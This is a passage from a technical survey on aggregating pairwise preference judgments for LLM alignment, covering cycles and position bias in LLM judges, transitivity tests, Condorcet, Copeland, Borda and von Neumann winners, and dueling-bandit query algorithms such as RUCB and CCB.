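The q(1 − q) calculation assumes independent mistakes, but an LLM judge can make the same mistake every time. Position bias is the clearest case. Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first when two are close, and the developer always shows A before B, B before C and C before A. If all three responses are close, the judge will produce the same cycle on every repetition. Reversing the order of each pair exposes the bias, because all three verdicts flip.

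Randomizing the order helps only if the developer asks about each pair several times. If the developer asks once and position decides every verdict, the verdicts are no better than coin tosses. Repeating the identical question would add almost nothing with a judge run at temperature 0, as Yu and colleagues' was, because that setting removes the random sampling of words.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, separate the two kinds of error in a related setting. They gave six models a description of a traveler's or tenant's preferences and asked what that person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If a model's answers reflect one set of values, the two methods should agree on average. Repeated calls reduced the random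 variation, but the two methods still disagreed widely. The study shows that an LLM's average answer can stabilize without becoming consistent with its other answers, though it tested dollar valuations and didn't measure cycles in pairwise judgments.

### Deleting cycles from the data

Some researchers treat cycles as errors and remove them. If they are right, the remaining judgments should be more accurate.

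Yu and colleagues filtered the verdicts that Qwen2.5-Max gave on AlpacaEval. Within each cyclic component, they ranked the responses by number of wins, then discarded every verdict that contradicted the ranking. This left about 80% of the data. They fine-tuned a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the filtered verdicts and compared it with a copy trained on the full set.

Filtering reduced the average share of responses in cyclic components from 64.28% to 50.50%, using the broad measure of intransitivity described earlier. Deleting a random 20% of the data had no comparable effect. But agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. With about 2,500 human labels, the sampling error on each figure is close to a percentage point, although testing both judges on the same labels makes the comparison somewhat more precise. There was also little room for improvement, because the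 human annotators agreed with each other only about 66% of the time. The experiment shows that a judge can learn to be more consistent, but it does not establish whether the deleted verdicts were wrong.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report a stronger result in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*. They had Qwen2-72B write ten answers to each question and asked three small models to judge every pair. They added up the three sets of verdicts, broke every cycle by deleting links with as little total weight as possible, and picked the top answer from what remained. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, so they used an approximation. The chosen answers scored an average of 56.05 across five benchmarks, compared with 54.87 when they pooled the judges but left the cycles in. With Qwen2-72B as the only judge, removing cycles raised the average from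 53.07 to 55.02.

Most of those benchmarks involve mathematics, programming or questions with a definite answer. A judge that prefers a wrong solution to a right one has made an error, so it makes sense that removing contradictions helped. Hu and colleagues also prove that their method recovers the true preferences with high probability as the number of judges grows. The proof assumes that a true order without cycles exists and that each judge gets each link backwards independently, with probability below one half. It therefore can't establish whether such an order exists.

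The method returns a winner even if no such order exists. In the example with three overseers, all three links have the same weight, so the winner depends only on which link the method happens to delete.

### Evidence that the inconsistencies have a structure

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether random variation around one ranking could explain LLM judgments. They asked seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, to compare 50 items in each of four tasks:

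- which of two jokes is funnier;
- which of two people a runaway car should hit (from the Moral Machine, a large survey of moral dilemmas);
- which of two US cities has more people;
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life.

The models compared every pair repeatedly, with four versions of the instructions, both orders of presentation and random letters as labels. Chawla and colleagues sorted the items by average win rate and measured how far each triple fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They then simulated judgments in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two items' average win rates, and compared the simulated shortfalls with the observed ones.

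The real judgments had larger shortfalls than the simulated ones in almost every case. This remained true when Chawla and colleagues analyzed each combination of wording and order separately, so position bias cannot fully explain the difference. The excess shortfall, measured as an average probability per triple, ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to about 0.09 for OLMo 3 on moral dilemmas. Even the 0.0002 excess was statistically significant because there were so many judgments.

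The test is for strong stochastic transitivity, so it does not show how many majority cycles there were. There was at least one clear cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model switches between several rankings, much like the professor. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, plus a chance of a random choice, and tested how well it predicted judgments on held-out pairs. It usually did at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and populations.

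In about a third of the combinations of model and task, the mixture fit settled on a single ranking even though the judgments had failed the test for one, so something other than switching between rankings must explain those failures. For half-lives, the fit used only one ranking for Gemma 3 12B and four for DeepSeek-R1 14B, but Gemma's excess shortfall was about twice as large.

A stable pattern can also be an error rather than a preference. City populations have a correct order, and DeepSeek-R1 14B got some of them wrong. Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, came third in two of the model's rankings, which together accounted for 41% of its judgments, and 41st in the ranking it used most. Asking the model again would reproduce these errors in the same proportions.

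Xing offers another explanation, in which overseers have one set of values but pay more attention to some differences than to others. The log-odds of preferring one response to another are

default + attention × (difference in true value),

where attention is never negative and the default covers anything that favors a response regardless of its value, such as its position or a polished style. Without defaults, every majority points the right way or is tied, so uneven attention can violate strong stochastic transitivity but cannot create a majority cycle. A cycle also needs a default strong enough to reverse at least one pair. Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, but C is confidently written and its mistake is hard to spot. Overseers may correctly prefer A to B and B to C, then prefer C to A because they miss the mistake. Most of them would make the same choice tomorrow.

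In this account, votes split evenly either because the responses are close in value or because they differ in a way that overseers don't notice. Votes alone can't distinguish these cases, and Xing proves that any set of true values can fit any observed win rates if the defaults are free to vary. So repeated votes can establish that a cycle is stable, but not that the overseer would endorse it on reflection.

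Response times may help distinguish errors from stable preferences. Xing analyzed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when they differed most. The time taken for a single choice gave some information about the size of the difference, while the choice itself gave almost none. But those participants could see the bars plainly. An overseer who never notices a factual error may take as long to answer as one comparing two equally good responses.

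### Testing for transitivity while choosing queries

A developer can test for cycles during data collection. *On testing transitivity in online preference learning* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) describes two ways to do this. In the passive version, an ordinary query rule chooses the pairs, and the test monitors the answers and raises an alarm if the rule's assumption of transitivity fails. In the active version, the test chooses the pairs itself to reach a conclusion sooner.

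Their basic test queries each pair until it is clear which response the majority prefers, then checks the resulting preferences for a cycle. Let n be the number of responses, h a distance from one half that every pair's probability exceeds, and δ the permitted chance of a wrong verdict. One version of the active test needs

n(n − 1)/2 × ln(n(n − 1)/(2δ)) / (2h²)

judgments, with the number per pair rounded up. With δ set to 5%, the totals for a single prompt are:

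| Responses | Closest pair 60–40 | Closest pair 55–45 | Closest pair 51–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 615 | 2,457 | 61,416 |
| 5 | 2,650 | 10,600 | 264,920 |
| 30 | 197,490 | 789,525 | 19.7 million |

Near-ties account for most of the judgments a test needs. Halving the distance from an even split quadruples the number required, and Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that no test can avoid this in the worst case. An exact tie can make the expected number infinite. Testing therefore takes the most judgments when a policy produces several answers of similar quality.

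A better algorithm saves judgments in two ways. It stops once it has enough evidence of one cycle, since one is enough to refute transitivity, and it skips pairs that can't affect the result. With three responses, if B beats both A and C, the preference between A and C cannot complete a cycle. Skipping pairs saves little, since the test can skip at most 10 of the 435 pairs when confirming that 30 responses are transitive. Finding a cycle takes far fewer judgments than ruling one out, and in simulations with four to eight options, the number of judgments needed to detect a violation mostly fell as options were added.

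Testing strong stochastic transitivity is harder still because it requires comparing two probabilities that can be almost identical even when both are far from one half. Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that no test with guaranteed error rates has an upper limit on the number of comparisons it may need, even when every pair has a clear majority. The experiments by Chawla and colleagues could reject strong transitivity with a fixed amount of data, but no fixed amount could guarantee a correct verdict whether or not strong transitivity holds.

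Few developers could run a full test on every prompt, but a rough check on one suspicious triple takes only 15 fresh judgments, five per pair with the order varied. If the overseer has a true ranking and is right 80% of the time, the cycle will reappear in the same direction only about 5% of the time. That figure is 10% to 14% for near-ties, so the check is less informative for them. The judgments must be new because, among thousands of triples, many will look cyclic by chance.

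A developer may also care only about the top of the ranking, in which case cycles among weaker responses don't matter. *Testification of Condorcet Winners in dueling bandits* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that searches for a Condorcet winner but can stop without naming one when it determines with high confidence that none exists.

### What to do about each kind of cycle

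If a cycle disappears as votes accumulate, repeating the query was the right response. The developer should repeat queries on pairs with a visible majority, because a few more votes won't settle a 51–49 pair. It also helps to let overseers report ties, since a forced choice between equally good responses is partly random. The developer must then count those reports as ties. Yu and colleagues' measure can treat a chain of ties as a cycle, which is partly why it rose when they allowed ties.

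If the cycle changes with the order or wording, the developer needs to fix the question. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating some items in later sessions, rewording them and changing their order before treating any answer as a preference. They would exclude or give less weight to answers from people who have no real opinion, and keep disagreements that remain after these checks. In their analysis of harm ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority classification for 18.6% of prompts, so a developer should report what they filter out.

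A cycle that remains after those checks may come from combining several consistent rankings. To check this, the developer can ask each overseer about all three pairs. If each overseer is consistent and only the group has a cycle, the developer can split the overseers into groups. Chawla and colleagues found such a split in human answers to the Moral Machine. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favored people of high status. If a single person or LLM judge produces the cycle, asking separately about accuracy, brevity and tone may yield a ranking for each.

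Splitting solves the problem only if the policy can act on the split. In the example with three overseers, each person has a favorite, and a policy that knows who is asking can supply it. A policy that must give everyone the same answer has to recombine the rankings, which brings back the cycle. Recombining criteria also brings it back unless someone decides how much each one counts. When nobody can justify such a decision, the developer has to accept the cycle and choose a target that exists even when the options can't be ranked.

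## Which responses do the four targets pick?

Of the four targets, only the Condorcet winner can fail to exist. The other three always exist, but they can differ from one another.

### Definitions

Suppose a developer knows the whole preference matrix for n responses to a prompt. A Condorcet winner is a response a with

p(a,b) > 1/2 for every other response b.

At most one response can beat every other response, because two such responses would have to beat each other. The size of the majorities doesn't matter, so a response that wins every comparison 51–49 qualifies.

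The Copeland winner is the response with the highest Copeland score:

C(a) = number of responses b with p(a,b) > 1/2.

A Copeland winner always exists, but there may be more than one. In a cycle of three, each response beats one other, so all three are Copeland winners. A Condorcet winner is always the only Copeland winner, because no other response can beat all n − 1 others. The Copeland score also ignores the size of each majority.

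The Borda score does take size into account:

B(a) = sum of p(a,b) over all b other than a, divided by n − 1.

A 95–5 win adds more to this score than a 55–45 win. The response with the highest score is the Borda winner, which always exists but may be tied. It need not be the Condorcet winner, because a response that narrowly wins every comparison can score lower than one that narrowly loses to it but easily beats the others.

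A von Neumann winner is a lottery, meaning that it gives each response a probability w(a), with the probabilities adding up to 1. It must satisfy

sum of w(a) × p(a,b) over all a ≥ 1/2, for every response b.

If a policy draws its answers from this lottery, no fixed response beats it more than half the time. Equivalently, the weighted sum of margins must be at least 0 for every response b. The size of each majority also matters here.

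Dudík and colleagues introduced the name "von Neumann winner" for an older idea. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) credits it to Peter Fishburn, who proposed it for voting in 1984 as "maximal lotteries". *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applies the same rule to comparisons between AI agents.

### Why a von Neumann winner always exists

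The proof treats the choice as a zero-sum game. Player 1 picks a lottery w, player 2 picks a lottery u, and each draws a response from their own lottery. Player 1's payoff is the margin of their response over player 2's, and V(w,u) is the expected value of this payoff. Since the margin of a over b is minus the margin of b over a, V(w,w) = 0 for every lottery w.

1. Whatever lottery player 1 picks, player 2 can copy it and pay 0 on average. Player 1 therefore can't guarantee more than 0.
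2. Whatever lottery player 2 picks, player 1 can copy it and receive 0 on average. Player 2 therefore can't hold player 1 below 0.
3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that the most player 1 can guarantee equals the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. By the first two steps, both must be 0.

So player 1 has a lottery that guarantees at least 0 against anything player 2 does, including always picking the same response. Such a lottery is by definition a von Neumann winner, and a computer can find one quickly by linear programming, a standard method for optimization under linear constraints.

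If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only von Neumann winner, because any lottery that sometimes picks another response loses to it on average. Liu and colleagues prove that if there isn't one, and no pair is exactly tied, the lottery must include at least three responses. A single response isn't enough, because some other response beats it. If a beats b, a mixture of the two loses to a, since it ties when it draws a and loses when it draws b.

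Suppose three responses form a cycle in which A beats B by a margin of x, B beats C by y, and C beats A by z. The von Neumann winner then gives A, B and C weights in the ratio y : z : x, so each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two.

Suppose A beats B 90–10, while B beats C and C beats A by only 60–40. The margins are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so A and B get a probability of 1/6 each and C gets 2/3, which can look odd because C has no large win. C gets the most because only B beats it, and B is a risky choice because it loses so badly to A. The Borda winner is A, with an average of 0.65 against 0.5 for C.

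More than one lottery can qualify when there are ties. Brandl and Brandt note that the von Neumann winner is unique whenever an odd number of people each rank all the options without ties.

### Five responses, two different answers

Dudík and colleagues give a five-response matrix on which the targets give different results. Each entry below is the probability that the row response beats the column response.

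| | vs. 1 | vs. 2 | vs. 3 | vs. 4 | vs. 5 | Copeland score | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.025 | 2 | 0.444 |
| Response 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.538 |
| Response 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.538 |
| Response 4 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.550 |
| Response 5 | 0.975 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.431 |

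There is no Condorcet winner, because every response loses to at least one other. Response 4 comes closest, since it loses only to response 1. It beats three responses, more than any other does, so it is the Copeland winner. It is also the Borda winner, though only just ahead of responses 2 and 3. (Dudík and colleagues report slightly different Borda scores, from 0.445 to 0.54, because they include each response's even match against itself. The order is the same.)

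The von Neumann winner leaves response 4 out altogether. It is an even lottery over responses 1, 2 and 3, which form a cycle with equal margins. To check this, average the first three entries in each column:

- against response 1: (0.50 + 0.25 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.500
- against response 2: (0.75 + 0.50 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.500
- against response 3: (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.500
- against response 4: (0.75 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.517
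- against response 5: (0.025 + 0.75 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.508

The lottery ties with responses 1, 2 and 3, which it contains, and narrowly beats responses 4 and 5. It is the only von Neumann winner. Any two von Neumann winners must tie with each other, so a second one could not include response 4 or 5, which lose to the first. Among responses 1, 2 and 3, the formula for a cycle gives equal weights.

The lottery beats response 4 because of response 1, which beats response 4 by 75–25. Responses 2 and 3 each lose to response 4 by 60–40. A policy that always gave response 4 would lose three quarters of its comparisons with response 1, while the lottery wins at least half of its comparisons against any response. But against an opponent drawn at random from all five responses, counting a self-match as even, the lottery wins 50.5% of the time and response 4 wins 54%.

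The outcome also depends on the exact size of the majorities. If response 4 beat responses 2 and 3 with a probability above 0.625 instead of 0.6, it would also beat the even lottery, even though no majority would change direction. Brandl and Brandt mention an earlier version of the rule, proposed by Germain Kreweras in 1965, that counts every majority equally. In this example, that version would give an even lottery over responses 1, 3 and 4, which includes the Copeland winner but not response 2.

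### What happens when a response has copies

A language model asked for many answers to one prompt will often repeat itself. A repeated answer should not change which response a good target picks.

Dudík and colleagues show that adding a copy of a response can change the Copeland winner. Suppose A, B and C always beat ten weaker responses, and among themselves A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each of the three beats eleven others, so all three are Copeland winners. If an exact copy of A is added, C beats the copy too and so beats twelve responses, while A, its copy and B each beat eleven. C is now the only Copeland winner, although nobody's opinion of any response has changed.

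Counting ties differently doesn't solve the problem. If a tie counts as much as a win, A, its copy and C share first place. If losses are subtracted from wins, C wins alone. B drops out of first place under all three definitions. The von Neumann winner gives A, B and C a third each before the copy is added. Afterward, B and C keep their thirds, and A and its copy split A's third in any proportion.

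Borda winners have the same weakness, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with colors. Two people prefer red to blue and three prefer blue to red, so blue wins. When green joins the list, everyone ranks it directly below red, so the first two people rank the colors red-green-blue and the other three rank them blue-red-green. Blue still beats each of the others by 60–40, so it is the Condorcet winner. But everyone prefers red to green, so adding green raises red's Borda score to 0.7, above blue's 0.6, and red becomes the Borda winner.

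Green is a clone of red in the broad sense used in voting theory, where a group of options are clones if nobody ranks any other option between them. Clones have the same record against every option outside the group, but they need not be exact copies, and here everyone prefers red to green. The von Neumann winner gives the group the same total probability however many clones it contains. It then divides that total among the clones as it would if they were the only options. If most people prefer one of two clones, even slightly, that one gets the group's whole share.

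Copies can also change the result in the five-response example. Here is what happens when response 1 appears more than once:

| Times response 1 appears | Copeland winner | Borda winner | Von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| once | 4 | 4 | 1/3 each to 1, 2 and 3 |
| twice | 3 and 4 (tied) | 3 | the same, with the copies of 1 sharing 1/3 |
| three times | 3 | 5 | the same, with the copies of 1 sharing 1/3 |

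Response 5 had the lowest Copeland and Borda scores of the original five. It becomes the Borda winner because it beats response 1 with probability 0.975, and each copy of response 1 gives it another near-certain win.

If an exact copy of a Condorcet winner is added, there is no longer a Condorcet winner, because the original and the copy tie and so neither beats every other response. The von Neumann winner divides the probability between them.

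A rule that handles clones well may need a lottery. Brandl and Brandt consider a second requirement, that if two groups of people would each accept the same outcome, the combined group should accept it too. They prove that, under mild conditions, no rule that selects options without giving them probabilities can satisfy both this requirement and independence of clones. If the rule must also divide probability among clones as described above, only the von Neumann winner satisfies both.

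### Which targets stay inside the Smith set

When there is no Condorcet winner, some group of responses may still beat all the rest. The Smith set is the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that response.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the responses divide into an ordered sequence of groups when no pair is tied. Each group is either a single response or a cycle, and every member of an earlier group beats every member of a later one. There is exactly one such division, and the Smith set is its first group.

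The Copeland winner always belongs to the Smith set. If s of the n responses are in the Smith set, each of them beats all n − s outsiders, while an outsider can beat at most the n − s − 1 other outsiders. Every member therefore has a higher Copeland score than any outsider.

The von Neumann winner also gives no probability to outsiders, the responses outside the Smith set. Suppose a lottery included both members and outsiders. An opponent could use the same lottery but redraw whenever the result was an outsider. The opponent would be even on average when the original lottery drew a member, and more likely to win when it drew an outsider. The original lottery would therefore lose overall, so it can't be a von Neumann winner. A lottery containing only outsiders would lose to any member of the Smith set.

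The Borda winner can fall outside the Smith set. In the three-color example, the Smith set contains only blue, but the Borda winner is red.

Membership in the Smith set is sometimes only weak evidence that a response is good. In the five-response example, the set contains all five responses, because response 5 beats response 1, which beats each of the others directly or through a chain of wins. In the earlier example with fourteen responses, the judge's ranking was consistent except that it preferred the worst response to the best, and that one judgment puts all fourteen in the Smith set. If every majority in that example has the same size, the von Neumann winner is an even lottery over the best, second-best and worst responses. The worst gets a third of the probability because it is the only response that beats the best, even though it loses to the other twelve.

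Staying inside the Smith set also leaves room for different lotteries. Shi and colleagues ask what happens if the payoff in the game is some function f of the preference probability, instead of the probability itself. They prove that, for any f that is continuous at 1/2, the solution always stays inside the Smith set if and only if

f(p) + f(1 − p) = 2f(1/2) for every p, and f(p) < f(1/2) whenever p < 1/2.

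The log-odds of the preference meet both conditions, but they would give a different result in the five-response example. Response 1 loses to response 5 with log-odds of −3.66, while responses 2 and 3 each beat response 5 with log-odds of only +1.10. The even lottery would therefore lose to response 5. Probabilities make the guarantee easy to interpret, since it is a win rate of at least 50%.

### How often the targets agree on web-search data

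The most detailed evidence of how often the targets disagree in practice, rather than in examples built to separate them, comes from the web search experiments in *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015). Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues compared 136 rankers, each of which orders search results by a single feature, such as PageRank. For each pair, they ran 400,000 comparisons in which a simulated user saw a mixture of both rankers' results and clicked on some of them. The clicks determined which ranker won.

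The data therefore come from simulated clicks on rankers, not judgments of LLM responses. The full set of 136 rankers had a Condorcet winner when the simulated user was looking for one particular page, but not when the user wanted to learn about a topic and kept reading after finding a good document. Zoghi and colleagues used the second kind of user, which they consider realistic.

They then drew 10,000 random subsets of each size and checked for a Condorcet winner. The chance of finding one fell rapidly as the number of rankers grew. Using preference matrices sampled in this way, they also measured how often the other three targets overlapped, counting a ranker as part of the von Neumann winner if it had any positive probability:

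| Targets | Share of matrices in which they overlapped |
|---|---|
| Copeland and von Neumann | 99.94% |
| Borda and von Neumann | 77.66% |
| Copeland and Borda | 51.49% |

Cases like the five-response example, where the Copeland winner gets no probability, are thus very unusual in these data. In 94.2% of the matrices, the von Neumann winner included every Copeland winner. The Borda winner differed from the Copeland winners much more often. In at least 26% of the matrices (the difference between the last two rows), it was part of the von Neumann winner but not a Copeland winner. None of those matrices can have had a Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner would have been the only Copeland winner and the only ranker in the von Neumann winner.

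Overlap is a generous measure of agreement with a lottery, because it counts a match when any one of the lottery's rankers agrees. If the von Neumann winner gives three rankers equal probability and the Copeland winner is one of them, a policy that follows the von Neumann winner still picks a different ranker two thirds of the time.

The lotteries at least included few rankers. Dudík and colleagues computed von Neumann winners for over a million matrices drawn from the same search data. The great majority gave positive probability to one or three rankers. Fewer than 0.03% included five, and none included more. These rankers also tended to have high Copeland scores, unlike the worst response in the example with fourteen. But all these matrices are parts of one large matrix, so they are far from a million independent tests.

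Simulated elections produce similar results. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) reports earlier simulations in which the von Neumann winner included, on average, fewer than four of up to 30 options. In one set of simulations, 15 voters preferred candidates whose positions were close to their own. The chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three candidates to 59% with 50, a milder decline than the one Liu and colleagues derive for a handful of labelers whose rankings are largely random.

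Candidates sampled from a single policy may behave differently from rankers or politicians. They are likely to include near-copies and produce close contests, the conditions under which Copeland and Borda winners change most easily. A developer who compares every pair in a small sample to count cycles, as Pokharel and colleagues recommend, can use the same judgments to measure how often the targets agree.

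## Which pairs does a search for a Condorcet or Copeland winner query?

Condorcet and Copeland winners depend only on which option wins each pair, so a search for either has to establish the direction of the majority in enough pairs. The number of pairs needed is easiest to see with an overseer who always gives the same answer for a given pair, because one query then settles it.

### What the learner has to prove

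To prove that a response is the Condorcet winner, the learner must see it beat the other n − 1 responses. With 30 responses, that means 29 of the 435 pairs. To prove that there is no Condorcet winner, the learner must see every response lose once, which takes n pairs because each pair produces exactly one loss. In the five-response example, five pairs are enough: response 5 beats response 1, response 1 beats responses 2 and 4, and response 2 beats responses 3 and 5.

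The learner doesn't know in advance which pairs it needs, but finding them takes less than twice as many queries. A knockout tournament eliminates all but one response in n − 1 queries. Only the survivor can be a Condorcet winner, so the learner then compares it with the responses it hasn't met. If the draw is balanced, the whole search takes at most 2n − 2 − log₂ n queries (with the logarithm rounded down), or 54 for 30 responses. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) proves that no procedure has a better worst case for the mirror-image problem of finding a response that loses to every other.

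Copeland winners can take many more queries. Suppose the winner has L losses. The learner must see its n − 1 − L wins, and must also see at least L losses for every other response, since a response with fewer losses would have more wins. If L is at least 1, this comes to (n − 1) × L pairs, because each of the winner's wins also counts as a loss for the response it beat. For 30 responses, the numbers are:

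| Losses of the Copeland winner | Pairs needed (out of 435) |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 29 |
| 2 | 58 |
| 5 | 145 |
| 10 | 290 |
| 14 | 406 |

A Copeland winner can lose at most 14 of its 29 comparisons, because the average response loses 14.5. The number of pairs the search queries therefore grows from about n toward n²/2 as cycles spread among the best responses.

*Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* also proves that, in the worst case, a learner has to query every pair to find every Copeland winner. *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2026) shows that even a quantum algorithm would need a number of queries proportional to n². The search is much shorter when the Smith set is small, because the number of queries grows no faster than nk log n if the set has at most k members. Once the learner has found the set, only comparisons among its members can affect which of them wins.

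### A search for a Condorcet winner

Real overseers do waver, so the learner has to repeat queries and keep track of how uncertain each result is. One well-known method is relative upper confidence bound (RUCB), which Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, designed for problems that have a Condorcet winner. Each round has four steps:

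1. For every pair, take the share of queries that a has won against b and add √(α ln t / N). Here t is the number of the round, N is the number of queries on that pair so far, and α is a constant above 1/2 (0.51 in their experiments). The result is an upper bound on p(a,b), the highest value that is still plausible.
2. Pick a champion, which can be any response whose upper bound is at least 1/2 against every other response. Such a response could still be the Condorcet winner.
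3. Pick as its challenger the response with the highest upper bound on its probability of beating the champion.
4. Query the pair and record the result.

If 1,000 rounds have passed and a pair has had 100 queries, the added term is 0.19. A response that lost 75 of those queries has an upper bound of 0.44 and can't be champion, while one that lost 60 has an upper bound of 0.59 and still can be. If the split stayed at 60–40, excluding the second response would take about 350 queries in total.

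When the champion clearly beats every other response, the rule pairs it with itself, which adds no regret. A developer who only wants to identify the winner would stop querying at that point.

RUCB doesn't need to find out how the weaker responses compare with each other. After an initial period, the number of queries on two responses a and b that are not the winner stays below

4α ln t / (smaller of Δ(a)² and Δ(b)²),

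where Δ(a) is the winner's probability of beating a, minus one half. The formula doesn't include p(a,b), so a near-tie between two weak responses does not raise the limit.

In simulated web searches with 16, 32 and 64 rankers, RUCB was more accurate than the best earlier method after about a fifth as many queries. The data suited RUCB because, at every subset size, more than 97% of the subsets of rankers had a Condorcet winner. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) later presented the first algorithm whose regret matches the theoretical minimum for this problem.

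A learner can save further queries by assuming that a Condorcet winner exists. Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2016), in *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem*, give an example with four responses. Response 1 beats each of the others 60–40, while responses 2, 3 and 4 form a cycle in which every win is 90–10. A learner that assumes a Condorcet winner can query the three 90–10 pairs, see that each of these responses loses to another, and identify response 1 by elimination, without having to determine the winner of any 60–40 pair.

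A search for the Copeland winner can't use this shortcut, even though response 1 is also the Copeland winner. If two of response 1's narrow wins were really losses, it would have only one win, and another response would have two. The learner has to rule that out by querying the 60–40 pairs. So the two searches concentrate on different pairs even when the same response is the answer to both.

### RUCB without a Condorcet winner

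In the five-response example, every response eventually has a clear loss, so none qualifies as champion. RUCB then picks a champion at random and pairs it with the response that seems most likely to beat it:

| Champion | Challenger | Challenger's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | Response 5 | 0.975 |
| Response 2 | Response 1 | 0.75 |
| Response 3 | Response 2 | 0.75 |
| Response 4 | Response 1 | 0.75 |
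| Response 5 | Response 2, 3 or 4 | 0.75 |

In the long run, each row receives about a fifth of the queries. These pairs are enough to prove that there is no Condorcet winner, so RUCB keeps collecting evidence of this for as long as it runs. The share of queries that go to pairs 2–4 and 3–4, which the majority decides by only 60–40, shrinks toward zero.

If the developer stops the search, RUCB returns the response that has beaten the most others so far. This is a reasonable guess at the Copeland winner, but RUCB's guarantees don't cover it. Zoghi and colleagues ran RUCB on five search rankers without a Condorcet winner, and its regret kept growing in proportion to the number of queries. Komiyama and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in a more efficient Condorcet algorithm. It had the lowest regret of all when there was a Condorcet winner, but a large regret when there wasn't.

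### A search for a Copeland winner

Zoghi and colleagues adapted RUCB to this problem in an algorithm called Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB). It keeps a lower bound as well as an upper bound for each pair, which gives every response two scores. The optimistic score counts the opponents that the response may still beat, and the pessimistic score counts those that it clearly beats. In outline, each round works like this:

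1. Pick a candidate from the responses with the highest optimistic score.
2. Consider only the opponents whose comparison with the candidate is still unsettled, meaning that 1/2 lies between the two bounds. Pick the one with the highest upper bound on its probability of beating the candidate.
3. Query the pair and update the bounds.
4. Drop any response whose optimistic score is lower than another response's pessimistic score.

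In the noiseless case, proving that a response is the only Copeland winner means finding L + 1 losses for every rival. CCB's bounds widen slowly as rounds pass, so it must occasionally recheck old results. For each rival, it therefore keeps a list of L + 1 responses that have clearly beaten that rival, and saves queries by tending to recheck the rival against those instead of all n − 1 opponents.

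The regret of a query depends on how far the Copeland scores of the two responses fall short of the winner's. Zoghi and colleagues prove that the expected total after T rounds is at most of order

(n² + (C + L) × n × ln T) / Δ²,

where C is the number of Copeland winners. If C and L are small, as they usually were in the search data, the part that grows with T is proportional to n. Earlier algorithms that worked without a Condorcet winner had bounds in which it was proportional to n².

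Δ is a distance from an even split that takes into account only the pairs between a Copeland winner and any other response, and the clearest L + 1 losses of each rival. Using the closest of all pairs instead would make the bound tens of thousands of times larger on average in the search data, where near-ties were common but few affected the result.

The n² term still matters when there are many responses, so Zoghi and colleagues propose a second algorithm for that case, Scalable Copeland Bandits. It compares each response with randomly drawn opponents, querying each pair until the winner is clear, and eliminates responses that win too rarely. It did much better than CCB with 500 options and worse with five. However, it may use many queries to settle a near-tie between two poor responses, which CCB can leave unsettled.

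Komiyama and colleagues choose the pairs more directly. They start from the current estimates and consider every set of reversed majorities that would remove the leader from first place. They then calculate how many times to query each pair to rule all of these out with the least regret, and query the pairs that are below their number. The exact calculation is slow, so they also provide a faster approximation.

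In tests with 16 search rankers and no Condorcet winner, the approximation had less than a third of CCB's regret. Their theoretical bounds differ by far more, with about 730 ln T for the approximation and 880,000 ln T for CCB. This suggests CCB performs much better than its bound implies.

### Where the queries go in the five-response example

Response 4 is the Copeland winner with three wins, while responses 1, 2 and 3 have two each. Reversing the majority on pair 2–4 would leave response 4 with two wins and make response 2 the outright winner with three. Reversing pair 3–4 would likewise make response 3 the winner. Any other single reversal would at most produce a tie for first place, so a Copeland learner particularly needs reliable estimates of the majorities on these two pairs.

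They are also the closest pairs in the matrix. A standard result in statistics says that settling the direction of one pair, with a chance of error of at most δ, takes on average at least

ln(1 / (2.4δ)) / d(p) queries, where d(p) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)).

For near-ties, d(p) is about half the squared margin, so the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the squared margin. With δ at 5%, a 97.5–2.5 pair needs about 4 queries, a 75–25 pair about 16, and a 60–40 pair about 105.

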